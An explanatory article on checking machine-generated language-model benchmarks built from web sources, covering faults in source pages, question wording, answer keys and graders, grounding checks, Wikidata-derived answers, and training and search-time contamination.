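# Checking machine-generated benchmarks built from web facts: correctness and contamination

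## What a machine-written question from the web consists of, and how it can be wrong

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. People used to write nearly all of these questions, but in the last few years research groups have increasingly had a language model write them from encyclopedia articles, news stories and public databases, and then scored other models on them. An item consists of a question, its source and its answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The generator is the model that writes the item, and the grader is the model or rule that decides whether a tested model's response matches the key.

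*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) offered an early way around the apparent circularity of a model testing its equals. The model that generates the questions is given a document, such as a Wikipedia article, that the models under test don't see. It can read the answers in the document, while the other models have to know them. Without the document, the paper warns, the generator may make up its answer keys, and it cannot write questions harder than it could answer itself. The benchmark therefore depends mostly on the document, and any error there can pass into the benchmark.

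### Why builders hand the writing to a model

The most obvious reason to generate questions by machine is price. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns the last 24 hours of news into multiple-choice questions. Its run of 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for $2.48 in model calls, and a second pass to check them cost $1.73, for a total of less than a fifth of a cent per question. Human workers wrote and reviewed the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's set of occupational tasks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval cost $500,000 or more, while its own generated tasks, at least 50 for each of 43 occupations, cost under $1,000. The GDPval figure is a rough estimate based on 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, all at the average wage. The paper reports low-to-medium confidence in this estimate and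 describes it as probably too low.

These comparisons somewhat understate the cost of machine-written questions, because they compare the price of model calls with human wages and leave out the people who check the machine's work (OKBench needed eight doctoral students for that). Harder items also cost more. *DRBench Pro* (2026), whose items call for whole research reports, lists $1,611 for 144 cases, or about $11 each, with four-fifths of the money going into the graphs of linked facts behind the questions. That total covers only the cases that were kept. The builders made graphs for 240 starting topics and kept 48, so if the discarded graphs cost about as much as the others, building all of them cost about $6,500.

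Machine-written questions are also quick to produce. *YourBench* (2025) rebuilt seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, using a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Each test took under five minutes and cost under $2. At that speed, a builder can write questions about last week's events, which matters because answer keys go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took five popular factuality benchmarks, picked out the questions whose answers change over time, and looked up the current answers on the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answer keys for those questions were out of date. One benchmark from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. The percentages may be slightly too high, because the automatic lookup was right on only about 90% of a reviewed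 sample, and a wrong lookup usually makes a correct key look outdated. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) keeps its questions recent by comparing two snapshots of Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entities, and using facts that appear only in the later one.

Fixed benchmarks also become less useful when the best models' scores are too close together to rank. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this saturation and measures it on 60 benchmarks. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, meaning that the gap was at most about 0.6 standard errors.

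That count is uncertain because it depends on a setting in the error formula, which treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. When the team changed this setting, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though their order changed little. There is also no good evidence yet that machine-written tests last longer. The fully synthetic ones in the sample showed little saturation, but they are new, and expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. The better argument for generating tests is that a saturated one is easy to replace.

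### One item, part by part

The following example is invented. A web page about a town called Harwick gives 1874 as the founding year of the town library and 1911 as the year in which the library's present building opened. A generator reads the page, asks "In what year did the Harwick library open?" and sets the key to 1911. Five parts now lie between the town and a model's score:

- the fact, meaning what actually happened in Harwick;
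- the web page that reports it;
- the question;
- the answer key, 1911;
- the grader, which compares a model's response with that key.

The fact can change, or the page can be wrong from the start. If the library moves in 2025, its "present building" is a different one, and a page that nobody has updated is out of date. If the building opened in 1912 but an editor mistyped the year, the generator copies the error, and a model that knows the right year fails the question. Benchmarks built from Wikipedia run this risk. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in the English edition contradict another statement there. The actual error rate could be lower, because one side of a contradiction may well be right, or higher, because the estimate leaves out every mistake that no other Wikipedia article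 contradicts.

Even if the source page is correct, the Harwick item's question is ambiguous. The generator took the date 1911 from a statement about the library's building but left the building out of the question. The question could reasonably be read as asking when the town founded the library, so a model could answer 1874 and be marked wrong. Checks that look only at the key miss this kind of fault. When Li and colleagues had people review samples of OKBench, one panel compared keys with the source articles, 25 per reviewer, and found every one correct. The Harwick key would also have passed, since 1911 appears on the page. A separate panel reviewed the wording of 200 questions and judged 92% clear. The published rejects include a question asking for the date of Pope Francis's admission to hospital "as of March 22, 2025", which reviewers found ambiguous.

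Most of a benchmark's faults can come from wording. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) counted 24 separate faults that experts addressed when revising 17 bioinformatics questions. Of these, 21 were incomplete or ambiguous instructions, such as a request for an "average density" that didn't specify which average.

An answer key can be wrong because a fact was miscopied, for example when the page has 1911 and the key has 1917. The error can also occur before the text reaches the question generator, when software converts a page or a scan. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of Thai exam questions. One question is how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer is seven, but text-recognition software had apparently read the Thai numeral seven in the options as the similar-looking three, and none of the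 options was correct.

The last part is the grader, which can reject a correct response. A tested model might respond that the library opened in 1911, in a building that a local brewer paid for. Even if the detail about the brewer is true, a strict grader may reject the response because the answer key doesn't mention it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two grading criteria. Under reference faithfulness, a response fails if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. The criteria agree on a correct answer with no added detail, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail added, such as the one about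 the brewer.

Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 model answers for factual correctness. A second annotator, working independently on 300 of them, agreed closely with the first (a kappa of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Every automatic method they tried agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other. For most pairings of judge model and answering model, agreement improved when the judge's instructions asked for factual correctness instead of faithfulness, so changing the instructions could fix a good part of the problem. OKBench's optional open-ended format has an even narrower rule, which requires the first line of the response to be identical to the key except for case and punctuation. Taken literally, this rule would reject "It opened in 1911" if the key were "1911".

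Truong and colleagues sort flawed items into three classes: ambiguous questions, which have several valid readings although the answer key accepts only one; incorrect answer keys; and grading issues, in which automatic scoring marks a correct response wrong because of its form. In one arithmetic item, for example, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The Harwick item, as first written, is an ambiguous question.

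The scheme sorts flaws by where they appear, so it has no separate class for errors on the source web page. Such an error appears as an incorrect key, and a checker can distinguish it from a copying mistake only by going back to the page, finding that the key matches it, and consulting another source. Other audits classify flaws differently. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) groups ambiguous problems and wrong reference solutions as benchmark errors, treats grader errors separately, and counts only the remaining errors against the model.

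The most common class of error varies widely between benchmarks. The Stanford team found about 30 flawed questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 93% of those were grading issues. Ambiguous wording made up about 3%, while unclear instructions made up nearly 90% in the bioinformatics revision. A builder who checks for only one class can therefore miss almost all the errors.

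### What the tested model may already have met

An item can be sound in all five parts and still produce a misleading score if the tested model got the answer in a way the test was not meant to reward. Training contamination occurs when a model is trained on test items or on text that gives their answers away. Search-time contamination occurs during the test, when a model with web access retrieves benchmark material. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as search results containing clues to the answer because they derive from the evaluation set. Asking about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, protects against training contamination but not against search-time contamination. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that a model can find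 solutions at test time even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

For either kind, it matters what the model was exposed to. The model may have been exposed to the fact in another source, such as a guidebook that gives 1911 as the date of Harwick's library building. It may have been exposed to the page the generator used, or to the item itself, with the question and key together, on a site that hosts datasets.

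*K2-Horizon* (2026), a model developer's technical report, lists several ways benchmark items reach training data, including web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include test portions. The developer's filter searches for short word sequences shared with known items. It removed 88,625 documents in its main pass, but according to the report it will not find paraphrased or translated items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also warns about fragments of solutions and records of discussions, which can point to an answer long after a developer has deleted the original question.

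*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes exposure to the item from exposure to the page by whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrase of the Harwick question could only have come from the benchmark, so it counts as exposure to the item. The Harwick page was on the web before the benchmark existed, so keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented exposure to the page.

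Whether exposure does harm depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability claimed. If a model learned the date in the Harwick item from a guidebook, the item can still test its knowledge of local history, but not its skill at searching, because the model can answer without searching. Exposure to the item itself is a problem in both cases.

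Researchers disagree about whether exposure to a question's source page counts as contamination, both in training and during search. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a newly written question should be less open to contamination even if its source was in the training data, while Angulo and colleagues class exposure to the source as a separate type of contamination. For search, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, count retrieving the article behind a question as leakage, though a milder form than retrieving the question with its answer. Under Han and colleagues' definition, however, a model that finds the Harwick page has done ordinary research, because the page does not derive from the benchmark.

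### Four views of what is enough to accept an item

Under the source-document view, an item is acceptable when a specified passage of its source supports the answer key. This property is called grounding. *YourBench* checks it by having the generator quote the passage and a program compare the quotation with the text. Under the database view, the builder computes the answer from structured records before a model words the question, as in *LiveSearchBench*. Under the several-sources view, independent sources must agree, and people judge the doubtful cases. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), for instance, dropped questions whose sources supported different answers. Under the response-pattern view, a question is suspect when the tested models that do well on the rest of the benchmark tend to get it wrong.

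Most benchmark builders combine these methods. Five researchers reviewed LiveSearchBench's database-derived questions by hand, and Truong and colleagues use response patterns to decide which questions a human expert should read first.

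## Accepting a question because its source document supports the answer

The argument for relying on the source document is that the generator can read the answer there, while the tested models have to recall it. Even a weaker model can therefore write a test for a stronger one. Anyone who doubts the answer key can also compare it with the document, so checking each item takes little effort.

Li and colleagues applied this idea early in AutoBencher, in which GPT-4 writes the questions. On factual subjects, the Wikipedia article should confirm the answer, but a model should be able to answer the question without the article. The paper reports that ChatGPT correctly answered about 60% of AutoBencher's questions, compared with more than 97% of those in LM-Examiner, an earlier benchmark whose questions a model wrote from memory.

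Some of that gap arises because AutoBencher also steers its generator towards topics on which a model has already done badly, rather than from the documents. Without the steering, the best model's error rate on the economics questions fell from 32% to 21%. That is still far above the 6% on MMLU's economics questions, although both versions favoured difficult topics in the final selection.

Crowd workers who checked AutoBencher's answer keys found errors in about 5% of items: 3% in maths and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. Li and colleagues compare this with error rates of 1–5% in human-built datasets. The rates for history and science are somewhat above that range.

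Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, make the same argument about reading and recall. Their generators have to justify each key as well as write it. The language model Llama 4 Maverick, which was also one of the generators, then scored the keys against the source passage, and generators of reasonable size averaged above 9.5 out of 10. This may be no better than a 5% error rate, because the average would also be 9.5 if about one key in eighteen scored 1 and all the others scored 10.

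The argument only works if the passage contains the answer. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers and cites the page where each answer lies. In the 52 cases where the system had shown its model at least one of the right pages, 45 of the model's 48 citations were correct. In another 45 cases the right page was missing, and although the model could return nothing, it cited something in 31 of them and was right in only 7. A model told to quote the text for every answer may therefore supply a quotation even where the text contains no support.

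### From a document to a set of questions

*YourBench* is the most fully described system of this kind. It turns any collection of documents into a test in six steps:

1. Software converts each PDF, Word file or web page to lightly formatted text. Where there are pictures, a vision model writes descriptions of them into the text.
2. A program splits the text into chunks. It compares the meaning of neighbouring sentences and starts a new chunk where the meaning shifts or the chunk would become too long. It also joins chunks from different parts of a document, for questions that need more than one passage.
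3. A language model summarises the whole document, because a chunk that consists of, say, a table can be hard to interpret alone.
4. Several generators from different developers each receive the summary and a chunk. They write questions and answers, and they must copy out the exact words of the chunk that support each answer.
5. A program compares the quotes with the chunk and discards items whose quotes match poorly.
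6. A program removes near-duplicate questions.

Using several generators widens the range of questions, since each model tends to produce different kinds. When the first step adds a vision model's description of a chart to the text, a generator can quote that description, and the quote will match the text exactly even if the description is wrong.

The last step compares questions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program groups questions whose similarity is above 0.9, keeps one from each group and weights it by the group's size. A topic that several generators chose therefore counts for more in the final score, but if the question kept from a group of eight has a wrong answer key, that error also counts eight times. Comparing the answers within each group could help catch such errors, because near-identical questions with different answers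 suggest that something is wrong, but the published procedure doesn't do this.

### The grounding score

The fifth step is the one that checks grounding. For each quote, the program looks for the stretch of the chunk that resembles it most. The resemblance is

2 × M / (length of the quote + length of the stretch),

where M is the number of matching characters. An exact quote scores 1. The item's grounding score is the average over all its quotes, and the item stays in the benchmark if the average is above 0.85. The team chose this threshold by trial, to remove ungrounded items without losing too many sound ones.

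Suppose an item has three quotes that match at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6. The average is 2.6 / 3, or about 0.87, so the item passes even though its third quote is partly invented and would have failed on its own. The more exact quotes an item has, the worse the remaining one can be. If all but one of n quotes are exact, the last only has to score above 1 − 0.15n, which is 0.55 for three quotes. With seven, the last quote could match nothing, because 6 / 7 is about 0.857. Using the lowest score instead of the average would prevent this, but it would also more often reject otherwise sound items with one slightly inaccurate quote.

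Some tolerance is sensible, since a generator may change a comma or a capital letter when it quotes. But in a factual question, changing a single character can make the answer wrong. Suppose the Harwick page reads "The present building opened in 1911" and the generator quotes it as "The present building opened in 1917". All but one of the 35 characters match, so the quote scores at least 0.97 and passes easily.

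Chauhan uses a stricter rule for numbers that a model reads from tables and figures, requiring each number to appear on the page exactly as the model gives it. This rule would catch 1917 unless that number appeared elsewhere on the page, but it would not catch a key of 1874 for the present building, because the page gives 1874 as the year the town founded the library.

A more basic limit of the grounding score is that it is calculated from only the quotes and the chunk, without the question or the answer. If someone changed the Harwick key from 1911 to 1874 and left the quote as it was, the score would stay the same.

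### What reviewers meant by a valid question

The *YourBench* team also had people review a sample of 2,000 questions, which their generators had written from documents published after 1 March 2025. Three annotators from a trained group of twenty rated each question independently, and the majority decided. On average, about 85% of the questions that had passed the filters were valid.

This number is a validity rate, the share of items that reviewers judge sound under stated criteria, so its meaning depends on those criteria. A valid question had to be clear, make sense in the context of the document, and be definitively answerable from the supplied chunk and summary alone. The paper's main text also lists "citation answerability" as a criterion, but the detailed list in the appendix omits it. The annotators must have applied it at least sometimes, because they faulted the quotes in all three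 published examples of invalid items.

None of these criteria requires the answer to be true in the world. None explicitly requires the key to be correct according to the document either, although the annotators saw the key and sometimes commented on it. The 15% rate of invalid questions is therefore not comparable with the 5% error rate in AutoBencher, where crowd workers checked correctness.

The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. If about 85% of all ratings were "valid", two annotators gave the same question the same rating about 78% of the time, and the vote was split on roughly three questions in ten. The average is still reasonably reliable, but many individual verdicts were close.

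OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest validity rate at 0.96, followed by Google's Gemma 3 27B at 0.93, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.81. Each of the 26 generators had only about 77 questions, which is enough to separate 0.96 from 0.81 but not 0.93 from 0.91. The overall average of 85% may also be slightly too high. Qwen2.5 32B ranked eleventh, so if the ranking covers all 26 generators, the average can reach 85% only if the fifteen below it scored almost as high.

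A high validity rate is also easier to reach with routine questions. The team measured how varied each generator's questions were, and scores ranged from 0.26 for o3 mini to 0.93 for Qwen2.5 32B. A generator can do well on both validity and variety, as DeepSeek V3 did with 0.90 on each, but a builder who picks one by its validity rate alone may end up with a narrow test.

### Questions that make sense only beside the document

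The annotators had the document in front of them, so a question could seem clear to them even if it left out necessary context. One question they rated valid asks how applicants will be contacted about "their scholarship application", and the correct answer is that all communication will be by email. The question doesn't identify the scholarship, so a model that has to answer from memory can only guess, even though the question is easy to answer with the document.

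Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rejected questions of this kind in *IndustrialKnowEval*. Their benchmark covers seven industrial sectors, including aerospace and metallurgy, and draws on standards, research papers and textbooks. The model Qwen-Plus wrote four questions from each of 12,151 source texts, for a total of 48,604. Automated checks removed 3,100 of them, and human reviewers then removed another 2,222, leaving 43,282. Of the questions the reviewers removed, 745 depended on the source document and 1,477 had other faults, such as ambiguity or gaps in the reasoning.

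In the automated stage, a program checked traceability by comparing meaning and searching for keywords to confirm that the answer could be "located in, or inferred from" the source text. This is more flexible than matching quotes because the answer can be worded differently. It is also weaker evidence, since two sentences can be close in meaning and vocabulary and still disagree on the detail that matters. The 3,100 removals don't show how many questions failed this check, because they also include questions with bad formatting or very short answers.

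Reviewers removed nearly 5% of the questions that had passed the automated stage, so the human stage was worth having, but we can't tell from this how many faulty questions remain. A few document-dependent questions may have survived. In a test where every question had the same single-choice format, models averaged only 54% on questions asking for a specific value reported in the source, lower than on any type of comprehension or reasoning question. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models being weak on precise numbers. But some of the values may appear in only one research paper, in which case the question tests whether a model has memorised that paper.

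### A real quote, a supported answer and a true answer

The word "grounded" can mean that a cited quote exists in the source, that the quote supports the answer, or that the answer is true. The grounding score in *YourBench* measures only whether the quote exists in the source.

The paper's own examples show how a real quote can fail to support an answer. One question asks how many children a woman named in a news story had. The key, "Four children", is correct according to the story, but the generator quoted a different sentence, about how positive she always was. The annotators rated the item invalid. Another item, about a bill on day care in Idaho, has a key that describes a baby's death as a pivotal moment that strengthened opposition to the bill. The quote is a relative's real account of the death, but it doesn't mention any effect on the committee. The reviewer noted that the quote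 didn't support the answer and that the answer was inaccurate. A check that only confirmed that quotes exist would pass both items, even though the second has an incorrect key.

People sometimes miss this problem too. Annotators accepted an item about a man who stopped an armed robbery at a juice shop. Part of the answer key is that an employee would return to work only if the man was nearby. The story supports this, but neither of the item's two quotes mentions it.

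A person or a language model has to judge whether a passage supports an answer, because the judgment depends on meaning. If the model that wrote a question also checks it, it may repeat the misreading that produced an error. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) therefore used a separate verifier model, Gemma 4 31B, to check the questions that Qwen3.5 122B wrote. Their benchmark tests whether models admit that they lack an answer. It has 700 questions that could be answered from the wiki of the video game Minecraft as of 31 March 2025, and 300 about additions to the game that the wiki documented only later.

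For each check, the verifier in this design reads ten passages returned by a search of the older wiki, rather than a passage chosen by the generator. It keeps an answerable question only if the passages contain the information needed to answer it and the short story that introduces the question doesn't reveal the answer. It keeps an unanswerable question only if the passages neither state the new fact nor answer the question.

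This comes much closer to testing support than comparing strings does, but it leaves gaps. The verifier confirms that the wiki can answer the question, but a third model writes the answer key from the source pages. Thakur and colleagues reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They found none that the older wiki could answer, but they dropped 21 malformed ones, such as questions about "steel", which is not in the game, or about a creeper attacking with a diamond sword. Such questions easily pass the verifier's check because no passage answers a question about something that doesn't exist.

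A separate verifier can also introduce its own bias. Gemma 4 31B, which verified the questions, was one of the 27 models evaluated on the finished test, and it had the best combined score for answering and abstaining when limited to a single search per question. The test included an unanswerable question only if Gemma 4 31B had already judged that the older wiki lacked the answer. This may have helped its score, because scoring well on the test requires a similar judgement. But a smaller Gemma model that was not involved in verification scored almost as well, so the family may simply be good at this task.

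An answer that its source document supports must still be shown to be true. The clearest evidence that support and truth can differ is an audit by Chauhan of a question-answering system's answers, not of a benchmark's keys. An auditing model was given only the pages the system had cited and was instructed to count a claim as unsupported if the pages did not state it, even if it was true. It classified 39 of 67 answers as supported.

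Chauhan had expected the supported answers to be right more often. Among the multiple-choice answers, 22 of the 25 supported ones were correct, against 15 of the 16 unsupported ones. The free-form answers fit the expectation, with 8 of 14 supported and 5 of 12 unsupported answers correct. These samples are too small to show that support makes no difference, but they do show that an answer can be right without support from the cited page, perhaps because the model had learned the answer from the paper during training or cited the wrong page. A supported answer can also be wrong, as three of the multiple-choice ones were.

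Support probably matters more for benchmark keys than for the answers of a system like Chauhan's. A generator writes its question from a passage it already has, while Chauhan's system started from someone else's question and had to find the right passage in a pool of 27,487 papers. Unsupported keys should therefore be less common than unsupported answers were in the audit. Rejecting them also does less harm. If Chauhan had withheld every unsupported answer, the system's multiple-choice accuracy would have dropped from 90% to 54%, since a blank counts as wrong. A benchmark builder who discards a correct item such as "Four children" loses only a question, which a generator can replace for a fraction of a cent.

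A source document can fully support a wrong answer if the document itself contains an error. If the Harwick page had a mistyped year, for example, the quote would match the page and support the wrong answer key, and a verifier that reads only that page could not find the mistake.

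## Computing the answer from a database before writing the question

A generator that writes questions from a document usually writes the answer keys too, and it can get them wrong by misreading the document. Starting from a database avoids this risk. A program first finds or calculates the answer from stored records, and then a template or a language model writes the question. A language model may still word the question badly.

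An answer key computed this way is also easy to reproduce and update. Anyone who runs the same query on the same copy of the database gets the same answer, and nobody has to judge whether a sentence supports that answer. If the facts change, the builder can rerun the query on a newer copy.

A database can also supply facts that the generator lacks. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used GPT-5 to write factual questions from memory at several levels of obscurity. About 82% of them fell into the two easiest of seven levels, regardless of the difficulty specified in the prompt. Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata and from records of computer scientists' publications.

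In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used database queries to check machine-generated questions and answers. GPT-4.1 read a set of linked Wikidata facts and wrote a question, an answer and a query. A program then ran the query and compared its results with the answer. Of 15,451 items, 10,787 passed. About 30% failed, even though a second model could rewrite a failing query up to three times. Reviewers judged 289 of 300 randomly chosen items that passed to be correct (96%).

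In that design, a model proposes the answer and the query only checks it. The rewriting step changes the query but keeps the answer, so a wrong answer can remain if the second model finds a query that returns it. Taking the answer directly from the query's result prevents this. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a useful question, though. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, found that 9.4% of the test questions in the same benchmark contained their own answer.

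### What a query is and what "COUNT=1" tests

Wikidata stores most facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. SPARQL is a language for searching triples. A SPARQL query is a pattern with blanks, and the database returns everything that fits them.

One of Cattaneo and colleagues' examples is the question "In which country did Francisco José Fernandes Costa die?" The first part of its query finds the place of death listed in Wikidata, Figueira da Foz, and the second finds that place's country, Portugal.

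"COUNT=1" means that a query must return exactly one result. If it returns none, the database has no answer to the question. If it returns two or more, an answer key that lists only one would omit other equally valid answers. The published sketch of *LiveSearchBench*'s simplest query stops after two results because a second result is enough to reject the question.

The following example is invented. Suppose a database has these entries for people connected with Harwick:

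| Person | Occupation | Birthplace | Town council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Bell | architect | Harwick | no entry |
| Tom Crane | architect | Harwick | no entry |
| Ruth Dunn | architect | Harwick | member |
| Hugh Ellis | architect | Leeds | member |
| May Frost | teacher | Harwick | member |

Suppose a benchmark builder wants a question whose answer is Ruth Dunn. A database query for architects born in Harwick returns three people: Bell, Crane and Dunn. Adding a third constraint, membership of the town council, leaves only Dunn, so the builder can stop adding constraints. The question becomes "Which architect born in Harwick served on the town council?"

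### From two snapshots to a question

The *LiveSearchBench* pipeline compares two dated copies of Wikidata and applies this test to the additions and to changed values in existing entries. The main test set uses copies from May and August 2025, and a comparison set uses copies from September and December 2021.

Filters then remove relations that make poor questions, such as links to images or official websites. They also remove entities with incomplete records or easily confused names. Finally, they remove statements that are contradictory or that editors have marked as deprecated (no longer to be relied on).

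The program writes questions at three levels. A first-level question uses a single new fact, as in "In which country will the ICLR2026 conference be held?", and must have only one answer in the database. At the second level, the program starts from the intended answer and adds constraints one at a time, running the query after each, until only that answer is left. One example asks which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. At the third level, the program makes a constraint vaguer, for instance by replacing Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another link, but the query must still return only one result.

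Templates then turn the query into English, using the current names of the people and things in it. The program runs a final query against the later snapshot, because substituting names, filling in templates or removing duplicates can change what a constraint refers to.

The team kept 300 questions from each pair of snapshots, with 150 at the first level, 100 at the second and 50 at the third. Five researchers reviewed all 600, inspecting the triples and the reasoning behind each question. The paper says they confirmed that the questions were valid and clear, but it gives no error count or measure of agreement, so the result is hard to compare with other validity rates.

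### Computing an answer with code

An answer can also be a number that appears nowhere in the database. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes a generator of questions that require both searching and calculation. A question might describe a mountain without naming it and ask for the air pressure at its summit.

The program first selects an entity, such as the mountain, and retrieves its numerical properties. It also collects chains of two linked facts, for example that a mountain pass lies in one range and that this range borders another. It then chooses a formula that suits the entity. For air pressure, the formula is

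P = P₀ × e^(−Mgh/RT),

where h is the mountain's height, P₀ is the pressure at sea level, M is the molar mass of air, g is gravitational acceleration, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Running the formula as code gives the answer key.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then turns the chains into clues. The pipeline checks each clue against its chain and against Wikipedia, and requires at least three clues from different chains. A second call to the model combines the clues and the calculation into a question. The pipeline then runs the code again to confirm the answer key, and rejects questions that are ambiguous or that reveal the entity's name or the answer.

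The surviving questions go through a two-stage verification cascade. The same model first tries each question ten times from memory, and the pipeline discards the question if at least half the attempts are correct. The model then gets ten more attempts with a browser, specialised databases and a Python interpreter, with the same threshold. Despite its name, the cascade tests whether a question is difficult, not whether its answer key is right. A wrong key can help a question pass because the model's correct answers won't match it. A final filter removes near-duplicates.

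### What reviewers found in the computed questions

Lee and colleagues had seven annotators review all 354 questions from this process, which covered biochemistry, finance, geophysics, history and computer security. Each annotator had more than five years' experience in evaluating question-answering systems or annotating language. They saw the question, the answer key, the chain of facts, the code and the supporting Wikipedia articles. To be valid, a question had to have clues that led to the right entity and unambiguous wording with no false descriptions.

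By these criteria, 268 questions were valid, or 76%. The other 86 had the following faults:

| Main fault | Questions | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect database value | 30 | 35% |
| Description that fits more than one entity or is unclear | 24 | 28% |
| Claim invented or overstated by the model | 19 | 22% |
| Wrong entity | 9 | 10% |
| Fact about one entity attached to another | 4 | 5% |

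Nearly two-thirds of the errors therefore arose in selecting and wording the clues, not from the stored values. Computing the answer first does not prevent such errors. In several biochemistry questions, Wikidata recorded that a compound had been found in an organism, but the model wrote that the organism produced it. In another, the model wrote that Nufenen Pass borders the Uri Alps, but the database recorded this about the range that contains the pass.

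Finance accounted for 22 of the 30 outdated values. Its figures came from company filings, which change every quarter. The other four domains together had eight in 250 questions.

The effect of an outdated value also depends on the formula. The team's grader accepts most answers within 2% of the key. At ordinary temperatures, an error of about 170 metres in a mountain's height changes the computed air pressure by only 2%, but an error of just 2% in a company's revenue changes its revenue per employee by the same percentage.

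The paper also reports that 84% of questions are valid "excluding" database errors, but this figure counts the 30 affected questions as valid. Without them, 268 of 324 questions (83%) are valid.

The 76% is less certain than it looks, because agreement on the 159 questions rated by two annotators was only 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The paper's first author therefore reviewed all the annotations and made the final decisions. The count of outdated values is probably the most reliable part, since outdated values caused only 4 of the 38 disagreements. Most of the other disagreements were about whether a clue overstated a fact or described only one entity.

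Old database questions can be much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 items from 16 earlier sets and reported that on average only 57% were correct. In one item, the answer to who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. People had written some of these answer keys by hand, so not all the errors are evidence against computed answers.

### One result in the database, several in the world

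A count of one shows only that the database contains one match. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of such databases, explains that they follow an open-world assumption, meaning that a statement missing from the database may still be true. In the Harwick example, Tom Crane has no entry for the town council. If he served on it, the question has two correct answers, and a model that finds his name in the town archives will be marked wrong.

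A builder usually can't tell from the database where such gaps are. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016) compares two Wikidata entries of the time. The entry for the film *Reservoir Dogs* was missing an actor, while the one for Apollo 11 listed the whole crew, but nothing in the data indicated which list was complete.

Cattaneo and colleagues generated questions from a 2015 extract of Wikidata and reran the queries on a copy from July 2025. One question asks for the director of an Italian film shot in French and adapted from the novel *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. The older extract returned only Fernando Cerchio. The newer copy also returned Henri Decoin, because it contained a second film that met every condition. The benchmark stores all the answers a query returns, so it covers gaps in the older extract that editors have since filled.

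A missing entry is more likely to hide a second answer when a relation can have several values, such as the clubs a person plays for or the councils they sit on. A conference normally takes place in one country, so a single entry is enough.

Some builders also search for competing answers. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes questions for training research agents, includes a search for entities that meet every constraint but are not the intended answer. In *Bathys* (2026), a model with web access attempts the question and looks for alternatives before it sees the answer key. Such searches can find an answer that the database lacks, but they can't prove that no other answer exists. *REDSearcher* (2026) calls its own search "not a formal guarantee of uniqueness", and the check in *Bathys* covers only the candidates that the model inspected.

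### A recent edit may not be news

Comparing two snapshots shows what changed in the database, but not why. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *WiDiff* that an edit to Wikidata may reflect an event in the world, a correction, vandalism or a disagreement between editors about how to represent a fact. They extracted Wikidata's edit history up to June 2025 and found that editors recorded a reason for only 35% of the changes that marked a statement as deprecated.

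A correction usually improves the answer key, but the corrected fact can be old. If an editor changes the opening year of Harwick's library building from 1917 to 1911 in July 2025, the program will treat 1911 as new, although models may have seen that date in training. Bulk imports also cause the program to treat old facts as new. In Wikidata's entries for scholarly articles, 91% of the changes to values were additions, and bots made 70% of the revisions.

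Vandalism in the database can make the answer key wrong. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) recall that someone vandalised Bulgaria's Wikidata entry in 2017, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem were told it was "Despacito", a pop song. If a snapshot had recorded "Despacito" as the only anthem, the query would have returned exactly one result, and the question would have passed a check for a single answer.

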